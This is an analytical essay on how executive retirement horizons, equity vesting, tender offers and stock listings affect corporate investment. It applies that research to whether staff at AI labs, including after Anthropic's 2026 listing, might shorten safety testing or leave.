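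People who expect the danger soon have no such reason to discount it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). A 40-year-old who shares that belief stands to lose nearly all her remaining life, so self-interest alone gives her a strong motive for caution.

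### What a share price can reflect

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, warned that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company had raised this concern. By the fourth day of the company's meetings with investors, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The price fell 8.5% on the second day, but this was probably not a reaction to the warning, which investors had been able to read for more than three weeks.

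Some buyers probably thought the warning was false, but the demand does not show this, because buyers who believed the warning had no safer investment to turn to. Extinction would wipe out every alternative as well. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) called the purchases "both perverse and sensible" for this reason. Paul Kedrosky, a partner at the investment firm MK Ventures, thought nervous buyers saw a last chance to make money before something worse happened, according to Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. The share price is consistent with all of these beliefs, so nobody can infer the market's estimate of extinction risk from it.

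Extinction risk can still affect share prices a little. If there is a 1% chance of extinction every year, money due in 20 years is worth about 18% less to buyers, because they may not live to receive it. But this lowers the value of every company whose profits lie far ahead, so a reckless lab's shares would fall no further than a careful competitor's. So although telling buyers everything about a lab's safety tests would remove the incentive to skip precautions against an ordinary accident, it would do little about the incentive to skip precautions against extinction.

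Share prices respond much more to what people do about the risk than to the risk itself. A law that delayed new models, or customers who left out of fear, would reduce profits that shareholders expect to live to collect. An employee with a large unsold stake would lose money from such a law even if it made her safer, while a colleague who had already sold would gain the same safety without the loss.

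## Studies of chief executives who are about to leave

Economists have looked for the horizon problem among the chief executives of listed companies, mostly by checking whether they cut research and development (R&D) in their final years. R&D resembles safety work because it costs money now and any benefit comes later. But listed companies usually publish what they spend on R&D, while few outsiders know what a lab spends on testing a model before release.

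### The original finding and its first challengers

Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that chief executives in industries with large, continuing R&D programmes spent less on R&D during their final years in office, and that share ownership made these cuts smaller.

Accounting rules make cutting R&D a quick way to raise annual profit. A company generally counts R&D as a cost in the year it spends the money, but spreads the cost of a factory over the factory's life. A chief executive who cuts $100 million of R&D therefore adds $100 million to that year's profit before tax. If she cancels a $100 million factory that would have lasted 20 years, she adds only about $5 million a year. An executive seeking a bonus based on annual profit would cut the R&D and keep the factory. Dechow and Sloan found this pattern, with no matching fall in spending whose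 cost is spread over later years. They also found no evidence that the R&D cuts were associated with poor company performance.

*Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover* (Murphy and Zimmerman, 1993) gave company performance a much larger role in explaining R&D cuts. A company with falling sales may cut its research and also replace its chief executive, so the two events can coincide even if she never thought about leaving. Using Forbes pay surveys from 1971 to 1989, the paper found that departing chief executives did not reduce R&D in their final years, and that the cuts came in the first four years under their successors. Both papers may be right, because Dechow and Sloan studied only research-heavy industries, where cutting R&D raises profit the most.

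Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected chief executives to cut investment in their final years, because bonuses based on accounting profit were an important part of their pay and many investments paid off only after the typical executive had left. They found instead that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be largest in those years, which they called surprising.

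### Why a planned retirement is better evidence

Suppose three companies each cut R&D by 10% in 2026 and lose their chief executive that December. The first is dismissed by her board after a year of falling sales, which could explain both the cut and the dismissal, and she may not have expected to leave when she set the budget. The second resigns in November after a quarrel, so in the spring she may have been planning to stay for years. The third retires at 65, on a date known since she took the job. Only the third clearly knew when she made the cut that she would soon leave, and her departure had nothing to do with the year's sales.

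Retirement dates are still imperfect evidence. Boards can persuade a successful executive to stay on, or ease out an unsuccessful one and call it retirement. A foreseeable date also gives the board time to change the executive's pay, which makes any spending cut harder to detect.

### Comparing an executive with herself

Some studies compare older chief executives with younger ones, and others follow the same people as they approach retirement. Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, found that the earlier evidence for cuts in R&D spending came mostly from comparisons between different executives. When he tracked the same chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US listed companies, he found no cuts.

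Comparisons between executives can mislead because companies choose whom to hire. A drug company that spends 20% of its revenue on R&D might hire a 48-year-old, while a cement company that spends 1% hires a 60-year-old. The executive nearer retirement would then spend less on R&D, even if neither executive changed the budget. *The CEO career horizon problem* (Lammertink, 2022) reports Cazier's finding that research-intensive companies tend to hire chief executives with longer careers ahead of them.

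In *Horizon problem and firm innovation*, Cho and Kim (2017) followed 681 US companies over ten years. Companies whose chief executives had short career horizons tended to produce fewer breakthrough innovations, partly because they spent less on R&D. The same doubt applies to this study, because the pattern would also appear if inventive companies preferred younger leaders.

Lammertink's master's thesis, which covers 290 large US companies between 2010 and 2020, found different results with different methods. Comparing companies within an industry gave some support to the usual view that R&D falls as a chief executive nears retirement, but comparing each company with itself over time gave none. Following each chief executive within each company gave the opposite result, with R&D rising as retirement approached. That result deserves little weight, because every executive gets a year closer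 to retirement each calendar year, so a general rise in research spending over the decade could produce the same pattern.

British evidence also points to little or no average effect. Conyon and Florou (2006), in *The pattern of investment surrounding CEO retirements*, found no change in R&D or capital spending as chief executives neared retirement at the 460 largest UK listed companies between 1990 and 1998.

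### Boards that see the departure coming

Retiring executives may be tempted to cut research even if studies find no cuts on average. Cheng (2004), in *R&D expenditures and CEO compensation*, found that changes in R&D and changes in the chief executive's pay were more closely linked when she approached retirement, and also when the company faced a small loss or a small fall in profit. The effect appeared in yearly grants of stock options. An executive who cut research near retirement could therefore expect a smaller grant, which might cancel what she gained from higher profits. If pay committees adjust grants well enough, executives will not make the cuts they are tempted to make, and researchers will find none.

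*CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* (Liu and Liu, 2020) compared different kinds of boards at S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2011. Its main estimate was that R&D rose by 0.1% of company assets in a chief executive's last two years before retirement, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. R&D averaged 4% of assets, and the margin of error includes a cut of up to roughly a tenth of that.

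Liu and Liu found that R&D before retirement was lower when the chief executive had more power over the board, by 0.3% of assets for each extra point on their power score. The score mainly measured the share of directors who had joined after she took office, and partly whether she also chaired the board. Retiring executives were also more likely to cut R&D where directors had served for a long time. This evidence is only suggestive, because Liu and Liu tested six board characteristics, and six tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive. Conyon and Florou found that separating the posts of chief executive and chairman made no difference to investment in the final year.

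Studies of share ownership conflict more sharply. Dechow and Sloan found that it softened the R&D cuts. But Driver and Guedes (2017), in *R and D and CEO departure date*, studied UK companies with high R&D spending and found cuts before a departure only where stock and options made up an above-median share of pay. One possible explanation is that owning shares and receiving pay in shares create different incentives if the executive sells when she leaves.

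Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, modelled an extreme case in which the chief executive owns the whole company and sells it when she retires. Shortly before the sale, she may learn privately whether a research project will succeed. She announces good news and hides bad news, which comes out after she has sold. Hiding bad news is also wasteful, since she might have to keep funding a drug that she knows will fail. A larger research programme makes hiding more profitable, so R&D falls before retirement even though she owns all the shares. The remedy in the model is to base a retiring executive's pay less on the share price and more on direct measures of R&D, much as Cheng's pay committees did.

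Paying executives later is not enough by itself to lengthen their horizons. According to Liu and Liu, Kalyta (2009) found that chief executives whose pensions depended on company performance used accounting choices to raise reported profits before retiring. Share prices also fell around those retirements. A pension that depends on results before the executive leaves rewards the same short-term behaviour as a bonus, even though it is paid later.

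### Contracts with an end date

Many chief executives have contracts with expiry dates set years in advance, so researchers can measure how much time an executive has left on her contract without knowing when she will actually leave. Cziraki and Xu (2020) collected 3,954 such contracts for *CEO turnover and volatility under long-term employment contracts*. As expiry approached, chief executives became more likely to leave, and their departures depended more on performance. Under the same chief executive, the company took more risk when she had more time left on her contract.

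Xu studied 3,717 US contracts in *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts* and found that the probability of departure rose by 20% with each year closer to expiry. Companies with ambitious plans may offer longer contracts, so Xu used differences between the courts of US states to isolate variation in contract length that the companies' plans did not cause. Longer horizons were still associated with more investment. The method fails if state courts also affect investment in some other way.

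In *CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Groen-Xu used regulation that limits the length of chief executives' contracts to study how contract length affects innovation. They estimate that an additional year leads to higher-quality innovation. Chief executives with longer contracts put more resources into exploratory research and gave their heads of research longer-term incentives. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of older and younger executives, because the regulation changes contract lengths for reasons outside the company.

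A longer contract gives the executive more time to benefit from a project, but it also gives her more protection from dismissal if the project fails, and these studies can't easily separate the two effects. Protection also has a drawback, as Xu found that chief executives on short contracts made fewer but better acquisitions. *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, a strategy+business summary of an earlier paper by Xu, notes that fixed-term contracts encourage investment "only up to a point". It also describes opposite worries about an expiring contract, that the executive may cut research to make profits look better or that she may start risky projects to make herself seem indispensable.

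The finding on risk is only weak evidence about AI safety, because a company's overall risk is a poor guide to the harm its products could do to outsiders. Still, if chief executives who are about to leave take fewer business risks, they might also be less eager to rush out a new model.

### Which conditions are present at AI labs

The retirement studies describe hired executives who leave on a known date and whose boards can see what they cut. People with a say over safety at frontier labs are often in a different position.

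| Condition | Retiring chief executive | Decision-maker at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| She knows she is leaving | Yes, often years ahead | Only if she plans her exit |
| The board knows too | Yes | Often not |
| The board can measure the cut | Yes, R&D is in the accounts | Only partly |
| The cut raises her pay | Yes, if her bonus depends on annual profit | If it raises the price at which she sells shares |
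| Her stake ends when she leaves | It depends on the shares she keeps | Often not |
| She has little career left to protect | Usually | Rarely |

The safeguard that Cheng found is the condition most clearly missing at AI labs. A pay committee can adjust a chief executive's pay to protect R&D because it knows when the executive will retire and can see the research budget. A researcher at a lab may privately plan to leave after the next tender offer, so nobody can adjust her pay to account for it. A board would also struggle to tell a sensible reduction in testing from a careless one. The null results for retiring executives are therefore weak reassurance about labs.

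A researcher who resigns suddenly over a September release had no reason to behave in July like someone about to leave. Even accurate records of who left labs, and when, therefore cannot show who had a short horizon at the time of a decision.

Founders fit the studies poorly because they usually have no retirement date or contract expiry. A founder who has run the company from the start arrived before nearly all of its directors, so she would score high on Liu and Liu's measure of power even if she didn't choose them. In their data, retiring executives cut R&D when they scored high on this measure. But Dechow and Sloan's result suggests that a large stake would discourage a founder from cutting R&D, provided she keeps it after stepping down. Founders may also care more than hired executives about how people will remember the company, which none of these studies measures.

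Most people who leave labs are also much younger than retiring chief executives, and someone who leaves to join or found a competitor still has a reputation to build. Even retirees care about who judges their work. According to Lammertink, Brickley and colleagues (1999) found that a retired chief executive's chances of a seat on her old company's board depended mainly on its share returns, while her chances elsewhere depended mainly on accounting profits. A researcher who hopes to move to another lab may likewise care most about the results that lab can see.

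A busy job market may also change how far ahead a chief executive plans. In Giannetti's model, from *CEO Incentives and the Structure of Managerial Contracts*, a chief executive who has few outside offers and runs a company with weak growth prospects takes a long view of strategy, even though her bonus rewards past performance. AI labs compete hard for staff and are growing fast, so neither assumption fits them.

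The shares an employee keeps after leaving can affect her incentives more than the departure itself. In the earlier example of a $10 million stake, the safety measure costs an employee $200,000 and brings her an expected gain of $250,000 if she resigns right after the decision but still holds half her shares in year three. She therefore has a financial reason to support the measure, while someone who stays but plans to sell 80% does not.

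Cash can also lead chief executives to leave sooner. Ladika and Sautner found that more of them left voluntarily when their options vested early, and many moved to board seats or new careers. Early cash may therefore be part of the reason their horizons are short, so a study that treats the departure date as given would miss some of the effect of early cash.

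## Studies of executives whose shares are about to vest

A chief executive largely chooses when to leave and when to sell her shares. If she learns privately that a new product will fail, she may sell shares and cut the product's budget in the same month, although neither decision caused the other. She has much less control over when her shares vest, because her board usually set the date when it granted them years earlier. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) used vesting dates to test whether chief executives invest less when they are about to be free to sell.

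### Why vesting dates help to isolate the cause

Suppose a board grants its chief executive shares in May 2006 that all vest in May 2009. In 2006 nobody can know whether spring 2009 will be a good time to build a factory. If the company invests less that spring, and hundreds of other companies also invest less in the quarters when their own executives' shares vest, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Vesting gives executives a reason to care about the current share price, because many sell some shares soon afterwards to spread their risk or pay the tax.

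Edmans, Fang and Lewellen studied 2,043 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US listed companies, between 2007 and 2010, excluding financial firms and utilities. Since 2006, these companies have had to list each grant to their top executives separately. On average, $785,000 of the chief executive's equity vested each quarter, but in 62% of quarters nothing did. The analysis compared quarters within each company, controlling for the company's share price, cash, debt and profits, and for the executive's age, time in office and other pay.

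Vesting dates are not always independent of investment. Some grants vest only when the company reaches a profit target, so cutting research could raise profit enough to trigger vesting. The results held without such grants. Boards might also have timed shares to vest in quarters when they expected few good investments, but they would have had to predict individual quarters years ahead, and the results also held for grants at least two years old.

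### How much investment fell

In quarters when $2.3 million more equity vested (one standard deviation), growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets at a yearly rate. For a company with the median assets of $856 million, that is $1.8 million a year. It would spend about $450,000 less than expected in the quarter itself, roughly the quarterly cost of nine engineers at $200,000 a year each.

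The evidence is weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. The level was lower on all five measures the researchers tried, but only one result was significant at the 5% threshold. The researchers suggest that executives find it cheaper to slow hiring than to dismiss people or abandon projects.

The link between vesting and selling is also weak. When $2.3 million more of their equity vested, chief executives sold only about $140,000 more in shares that quarter, or about six cents for each extra dollar.

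An executive who sells shares before the company reports the quarter's profit benefits from a spending cut only if buyers learn early that profit will be higher. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that stock analysts raised their profit forecasts in quarters with more vesting equity. Companies also issued more upbeat profit guidance, which on average lifted the share price by 2.5% relative to the market. Chief executives made 67% of their sales in such quarters within 20 trading days of the guidance, compared with about 43% if they had spread the sales evenly. Many companies let insiders trade only in the period just after they announce results, which may explain some of the clustering, but the executives still sold at the higher price.

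The same increase in vesting equity also made a company four percentage points more likely to beat the analysts' forecast by a cent a share or less, from an average of 11%. It did not make a bigger beat more likely. This fits an executive who wants buyers to expect nearly all of the good news before she sells, but does not want the company to miss its forecast afterwards.

### An accounting change that made options vest early

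In 2004, US accounting rule-makers adopted FAS 123-R, which required companies to deduct the cost of stock options from profit, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge for those older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect, and 723 did so. This early vesting removed 78% of the incentive that their chief executives had from unvested equity, according to Ladika and Sautner's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*.

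Companies that sped up vesting may have differed from those that did not, so Ladika and Sautner used differences in when the rule took effect. It applied to each company from its first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. A company whose year began in January had until the end of 2005 to speed up vesting, while one whose year began in April had until the end of March 2006. The two kinds of company were otherwise very similar, so comparing their spending in each year helps to isolate the effect of early vesting.

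Early vesting led the median company to cut total investment by $14 million. The cuts were larger where the chief executive's incentives had shortened more. The companies soon reported higher profits and beat forecasts more often, and their share prices rose in the short term. Over the next year their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

This effect is much larger than the $1.8 million in the other study, but the accounting change was also much more drastic than one quarter of heavy vesting. A lab that suddenly let staff sell most of their holdings would resemble the accounting change more closely than routine vesting does. Some of the fall in investment may also have come from executives who were planning to leave, since *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* found that executives' voluntary departure rate rose from 5% to 21% after the change.

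Investors could in principle look up the spending cuts and discount the extra profit. *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets* (Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) used the same rule to show that investors do not always make such adjustments. Companies had previously disclosed the cost of options only in footnotes. When they began to subtract it from profit, analysts and investors valued the companies less, although their underlying profitability had not changed.

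### News, share buybacks and acquisitions

Executives can also raise the share price with announcements. *Strategic news releases in equity vesting months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) found that chief executives released 20% more discretionary news (news whose timing they could choose) in months when their vesting schedules suggested that they would sell. Only positive news increased. Releases fell in the months just before and after, so executives seem to have moved some announcements into the vesting month. The news raised the share price temporarily, and the executives sold shortly afterwards.

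A lab can also choose when to announce a new model. If it moved the model's release from September to August because a share sale was due, the safety team could lose a month of testing. Moving a press release does no comparable harm, so the study doesn't show that executives would rush out a product that wasn't ready.

*The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) studies share buybacks and acquisitions, whose results are easier to judge than those of a research cut. If a company buys back its own shares and the price then falls, it has overpaid, whatever caused the fall, whereas nobody can observe what a cancelled project would have earned. Acquisitions are also useful to study because they have an announcement date and are large enough to affect the share price for years.

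A study of monthly data from 2006 to 2015 found that an increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback that month by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 24.5%. The extra buybacks amounted to about $6 million a year. The chance of announcing an acquisition rose by 0.2 percentage points, from an average of 5.7%.

The same increase in vesting equity was associated with share returns 0.44% lower in each of the first two years after a buyback and 0.19% lower in the third. The difference was larger in the fifth of cases with the most vesting equity. In those cases, the shares beat those of similar companies by about 0.2% in the month of the buyback, then lagged by 1.0% to 1.6% in the second year. More vesting equity was also associated with lower returns after acquisitions and a greater chance that the company would write down the value of what it had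 bought.

Chief executives tended to sell their own shares shortly after their companies bought shares back, which is hard to explain if the executives thought the shares were cheap. Edmans, Fang and Huang suggest banning executives from selling for a short period after a buyback.

One paper uses Bazaarvoice as an example. The company bought its competitor PowerReviews in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of shares. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal, which internal messages had described as a way to eliminate the company's main competitor. The share price later fell below $7. The paper argues that even if the executives had suspected a lawsuit was likely, it would have mattered little to them because they could sell first. The case doesn't show that vesting caused the deal, but people who worry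 about insiders selling shares early at AI labs fear the same sequence, with an accident in place of the lawsuit.

### Did the cuts remove waste?

Chief executives may invest too much, for instance because they like running a bigger company. If so, concern for this quarter's share price might lead them to cancel projects not worth funding, and shareholders would gain. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen could not rule this out, because they could see how much companies invested but not how good the investments were.

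There was no sign of a wider drive for efficiency, as neither sales growth nor the ratio of costs to sales changed when more equity vested. Investment also partly recovered over the next three quarters, although the recovery was not significant in every measure. An executive who had cancelled a wasteful project would be unlikely to restart it a few months later.

They also divided the companies into pairs of groups. The table converts their estimates into the fall in yearly investment growth, as a percentage of assets, when an additional $2.3 million of equity vests.

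| What divides the companies | Group with the larger cut | Group with the smaller cut |
|---|---|---|
| Share owned by institutions, such as pension funds | Low: 0.41% | High: 0.06% |
| Number of investors holding at least 1% | Few: 0.43% | Many: 0.02% |
| Chief executive's age | Older: 0.37% | Younger: 0.01% |
| Company's age | Older: 0.29% | Younger: 0.03% |

None of the cuts in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Large investors have more reason to study a company's long-run prospects, and younger executives have longer careers to protect, so both results fit the view that the cuts were short-sighted. With another measure of investment, the ownership results held but the two age results did not.

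Frontier labs are young companies and often have large investors who follow them closely, so they would mostly fall in the right-hand column. The vesting studies therefore give less reason to expect research cuts at labs than the average effect suggests. But large investors may be much better at judging a research programme than at judging whether a model had enough safety testing.

Other evidence makes waste a less likely explanation. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), cited by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet profit targets, and about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. Bhojraj and colleagues (2009), cited by Edmans, Fang and Huang, studied companies that narrowly beat forecasts while spending little on research or advertising, or using favourable accounting.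 Their shares did 2% to 4% better in the short term than those of companies that narrowly missed without such measures, then 15% to 41% worse over the next three years.

Evidence on longer-term pay also supports the short-termism view. *Does a long-term orientation create value?* examined companies that adopted shareholder proposals for longer-term executive pay. Their share prices rose significantly, and their operating profits rose after two years.

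### Small effects at listed companies

The $1.8 million cut in investment is only 0.2% of the median company's assets, but that is 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. The cut is for a quarter with unusually heavy vesting. Compared with no vesting, the average vesting of $785,000 would imply a cut of about $600,000 a year by the same estimate.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen reply that very large cuts would be implausible because a board would probably notice and stop them, and because chief executives still held an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity, which would lose value if they damaged the company. They also estimate that an average executive who sold shortly after upbeat guidance gained only about $24,000 from the 2.5% rise in price, but they cite evidence that small sums can influence wealthy people. For example, company directors attend more meetings when they receive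 fees that average $1,000. The same 2.5% rise would be worth $250,000 to someone at a lab selling $10 million of shares.

The studies cover chief executives of listed US companies, whose quarterly profits analysts forecast. A private lab has no public quarterly results to manage. The research method is also hard to repeat at a private lab, because staff sell their shares in tender offers, which the company may schedule at short notice when investors are excited about a new model. A burst of releases around an offer would then be weak evidence that the sale caused them.

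A listed lab is more like the companies in these studies than a private lab is, because its staff face fixed vesting and lock-up dates and investors watch its quarterly results. The investment study suggests that boards spread vesting evenly over the year, so that no single quarter matters too much to an executive. A yearly tender offer has the opposite effect, since staff whose shares vested in different quarters all sell on the same day.

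### When safety work would behave like research spending

Safety work would follow the same pattern as research spending if cutting it made the company look better before a sale and any resulting harm appeared afterwards. The sellers would also need enough influence over the decision to cut it, and buyers would have to underestimate the risk, as in the $10 million example.

Buyers of lab shares probably care more about growth and new models than about this quarter's profit. Saving $10 million on safety tests might do little for the share price, but releasing a model two months earlier could bring in customers and favourable news before the sale. If lab staff respond to share sales as chief executives respond to vesting, they are more likely to shorten safety testing than to cut its budget.

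Safety testing is also harder to postpone than research. A company that delays a research project by one quarter can often catch up in the next, as the partial recovery in investment suggests. A lab can run a skipped test after release, but by then the public has been using the model, and a lab that has published the model for download cannot take it back.

Two related findings suggest opposite effects of vesting on harm to customers and other outsiders. Van Alfen (2018), whom Edmans, Fang and Huang cite, found that vesting equity damaged a company's reputation in its product market. That could happen if executives neglected product quality before selling. Salitskiy (2015), cited in the investment study, linked vesting equity to less risk-taking, which might make an executive less willing to rush out a doubtful product.

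Some companies' figures for research spending were missing, and Edmans, Fang and Lewellen counted these as zero (the results held when they left out those companies). Safety spending is likely to be much harder to identify, because some of it pays for researchers' salaries and computing time that also serve other purposes. The same experiment may make a model both safer and more useful, so a company could reasonably describe it as either kind of work.

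Suppose a lab moves $30 million of computing from safety tests to training its next model. If it counts both as research and development, its published research spending and its profit stay the same. If it then releases the model two months early, its accounts show two extra months of revenue, which looks like success. To detect the cut in testing, an outsider would need to know how long the lab had planned to test the model and how long it did.

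## Studies of ordinary staff who become able to sell

An engineer or safety researcher usually can't cut a research budget as a chief executive can, but she can leave, lose interest in her work, or object when a manager cuts a test short. She also has far less effect on the share price. At Anthropic's value after its second day of trading, an employee with $10 million of its shares would lose about $620 if her careless work cost the company $100 million. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) makes the general point that one ordinary employee's conduct barely changes a firm's value, and gives retention as another reason for granting her options.

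People with a say over releases fall between executives and ordinary staff. A researcher with $10 million in shares would lose $5 million if she approved a model that later halved the share price. Research on executives is probably the better guide to her release decisions, and research on ordinary staff the better guide to whether she stays and how well she works.

### Waiting for options to vest

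*The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracks staff turnover at individual workplaces after companies granted large numbers of stock options to employees at all levels. Such options typically vest in three years. Turnover was lower by about 2% of the workforce a year in the year of the grant and the next two years. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover was higher than normal, which offset 87% of the earlier reduction.

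At a company with 1,000 staff, of whom 200 leave in an ordinary year, a large grant would keep 20 extra people a year, or 60 over three years. In the fourth year, about 52 more people than usual would leave. The true number may be closer to 60, because some companies made a second large grant that gave people a new reason to wait.

Aldatmaz and colleagues found the pattern only where the stock market had risen since the grant. After a fall, the options are worth little, so staff have little reason to wait for them. This makes it less likely that companies were just granting options when they expected staff to stay anyway. The working-paper version of *The Option To Quit* also found a larger effect at market leaders, meaning companies with unusually high valuations, market shares or profit margins.

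Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) measured the timing more precisely in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, using records of individual employees and vesting dates that fell almost at random. They estimated that the quitting rate of option holders rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting, and rose more when their unexercised options were worth more. Only voluntary departures bunched just after vesting. On average, the options delayed a departure by just three to five months.

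This fits with *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, which found that chief executives left more often after the accounting change described earlier let them keep 33% more of their options when they left.

When options vest at a listed company, an employee can leave without losing them and can also sell the shares at once, so these studies cannot separate the two effects. At a private lab, vesting and the chance to sell can be years apart, as they were for Hanna. Many labs also vest equity every few months, so most of a grant does not vest on any one date. If departures from labs cluster, they are more likely to do so around tender offers and the end of lock-ups than around vesting dates.

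### Companies that listed and companies that called it off

A stock-market listing is closer to the event that matters here, since it lets staff sell shares they have accumulated over years. But comparing a company's research before and after its listing is misleading, because companies often list soon after a breakthrough. Their research would then look worse in later years even if the listing had no effect.

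Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared technology companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. Companies choose whether to withdraw, so the two groups could differ in other ways. To address this, he used stock market movements that the companies did not control. If the NASDAQ, the technology-heavy US stock index, fell in the two months after a company filed, the company was more likely to withdraw, for a reason unrelated to its researchers. As a check, Bernstein found that NASDAQ movements after companies had made their decision did not predict the quality of their later research.

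Shai Bernstein's "Does Going Public Affect Innovation?" found that going public reduced the quality of companies' patents by 40% over five years but did not change their number. Quality here means how often later patents cited a company's patents, compared with other patents of the same year and technology.

The result depends on the NASDAQ method. In the fuller working paper, Bernstein (2011) found no difference in a simple comparison of listed and withdrawn companies, apparently because the more inventive companies were also more likely to complete their listings. The method also applies only to companies whose decision to list depended on the market, and a lab that needs to list to pay for computing might do so in almost any market. When Bernstein reran the analysis on extreme market movements, which sway more companies, the effect was about the same size.

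The working paper also followed individual inventors through the company named on each of their patents:

- Inventors at companies that listed were 18% more likely to leave in the five years after filing. Those who left had produced more-cited patents than those who stayed, whereas at companies that withdrew, the better inventors tended to stay.
- The patents of those who stayed fell in quality by 48%.
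- Listed companies hired many more inventors from elsewhere. The newcomers' patents were better than those of the people who had stayed, but not as good as the leavers' earlier work.

The method counts an inventor as leaving only if she later patents at another company. It misses inventors who sold their shares and stopped working, so the true loss of experienced people may have been larger.

### Cash or market pressure

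Bernstein had no data on what inventors were paid, so he could not test whether cash caused the departures. He did find a sign that managers mattered. After listing, patent quality fell by 64% in companies with a separate chair, but by a statistically insignificant 20% where the chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove. Inventors were more likely to leave only in the companies with a separate chair. Andrews (2013), summarising the research for Stanford's business school, explains that chief executives who also chair the board can better resist pressure from investors.

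Staff could presumably sell their shares whether or not their company had a powerful chief executive, so cash alone does not explain the gap. Cash might explain part of the overall fall, and companies with powerful chief executives may differ in other ways. If control protects research, Anthropic's research should suffer less than that of a typical newly listed company, because its founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote.

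Google warned in its 2004 prospectus that senior staff whose first options had fully vested might lack a financial reason to stay. Bernstein notes that Google gave them only modest further grants, to avoid large gaps in pay between colleagues. A lab willing to accept such gaps can make new grants to the people it most wants to keep.

### Where the leavers went

Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, applied the NASDAQ method to 3,400 US companies that filed to list between 1992 and 2006, using census records of their staff. They counted staff who, three years after the filing, were among the five highest earners at a company no more than three years old. On average, 2.3% of staff were. Completing a listing raised this share by 5.3 percentage points, although they also describe the effect as a doubling, which would be a smaller rise.

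The extra departures came mainly from the better-paid half of staff and from the younger half, and the effect was stronger in high-tech industries. Listing did not change the rate at which people left for established companies. The worker records cover 31 states but not California, where many AI companies are based.

Babina and colleagues attribute the departures to listed companies becoming less willing to experiment, which drives out people who want to try new things. Money from share sales could produce much the same pattern, because better-paid staff probably held more shares and a young employee without savings gains the most freedom from a first large payout. In *Innovator's Dilemma*, a later essay for a general audience, Bernstein (2017) considers both explanations consistent with his findings on inventors who left. Early staff may have made enough money not to need the job, or they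 may dislike working at a larger and more bureaucratic company.

Many of the leavers took demanding jobs at new companies, and Bernstein found that listed companies produced more spin-offs. This is evidence against the simplest worry about cash, that rich employees stop doing useful work. Someone who believes that her employer neglects a line of research can use the money to pursue it elsewhere. But neither paper measures whether the leavers did better work than they would have by staying.

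These departures matter a great deal for safety decisions. A researcher who leaves a lab to found a testing organisation may do better research there, but she loses her say over the lab's releases and probably her access to its unreleased models. If she joins a competitor instead, her old lab loses her experience and the race between labs may speed up.

The fall in the quality of work by inventors who stayed is harder to reconcile with the view that cash makes staff bolder, since bolder staff should have tried more ambitious projects. These inventors may have lost interest, lost their best colleagues, or worked on safer projects that managers chose. Patent data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and they don't measure whether staff became more willing to object to decisions.

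### Share sales at private companies

A tender offer gives staff cash without exposing the company to quarterly reporting or a daily share price. Studying what happens after one would therefore help separate the effect of cash from the effect of market pressure. No academic study seems to do this, and the available figures come mostly from firms that serve the private-share market.

Carta, which administers tender offers, handled 71 of them in the first half of 2026, worth about $3 billion, according to its report *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high* (2026). In the median offer of the second quarter, 57.9% of eligible sellers took part. Walker (2026), in *Startup Tender Offers Hit Record 16K Employees in 2025*, counted 16,538 people who sold in Carta's offers in 2025, about a fifth of them former employees. He writes that executives used to fear staff would quit when a tender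 offer took place, but now see the offers as a way to keep people. He calls this the "general vibe" and gives no figures on departures.

OpenAI's 2024 share sale could help show whether being able to sell makes staff more likely to leave. It covered only units more than two years old, so an employee whose grant was 25 months old could sell while a colleague whose grant was 23 months old could not. If employees just over the cutoff left more often in the following year than those just under it, cash would be a likely cause. Comparing people who sold with people who didn't would be less reliable, because someone already planning to leave has more reason to sell. OpenAI has the records to make the cutoff comparison, though employees excluded for a few months may only delay leaving until the next sale.

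### What to expect of safety research after a listing

If safety researchers behave like the staff in these studies, the first effect will be departures, within months of each date when staff can sell. Anthropic releases its staff's shares in stages, which should spread the departures over 2027. The most influential researchers would be the most likely to leave, and many of them would join young organisations.

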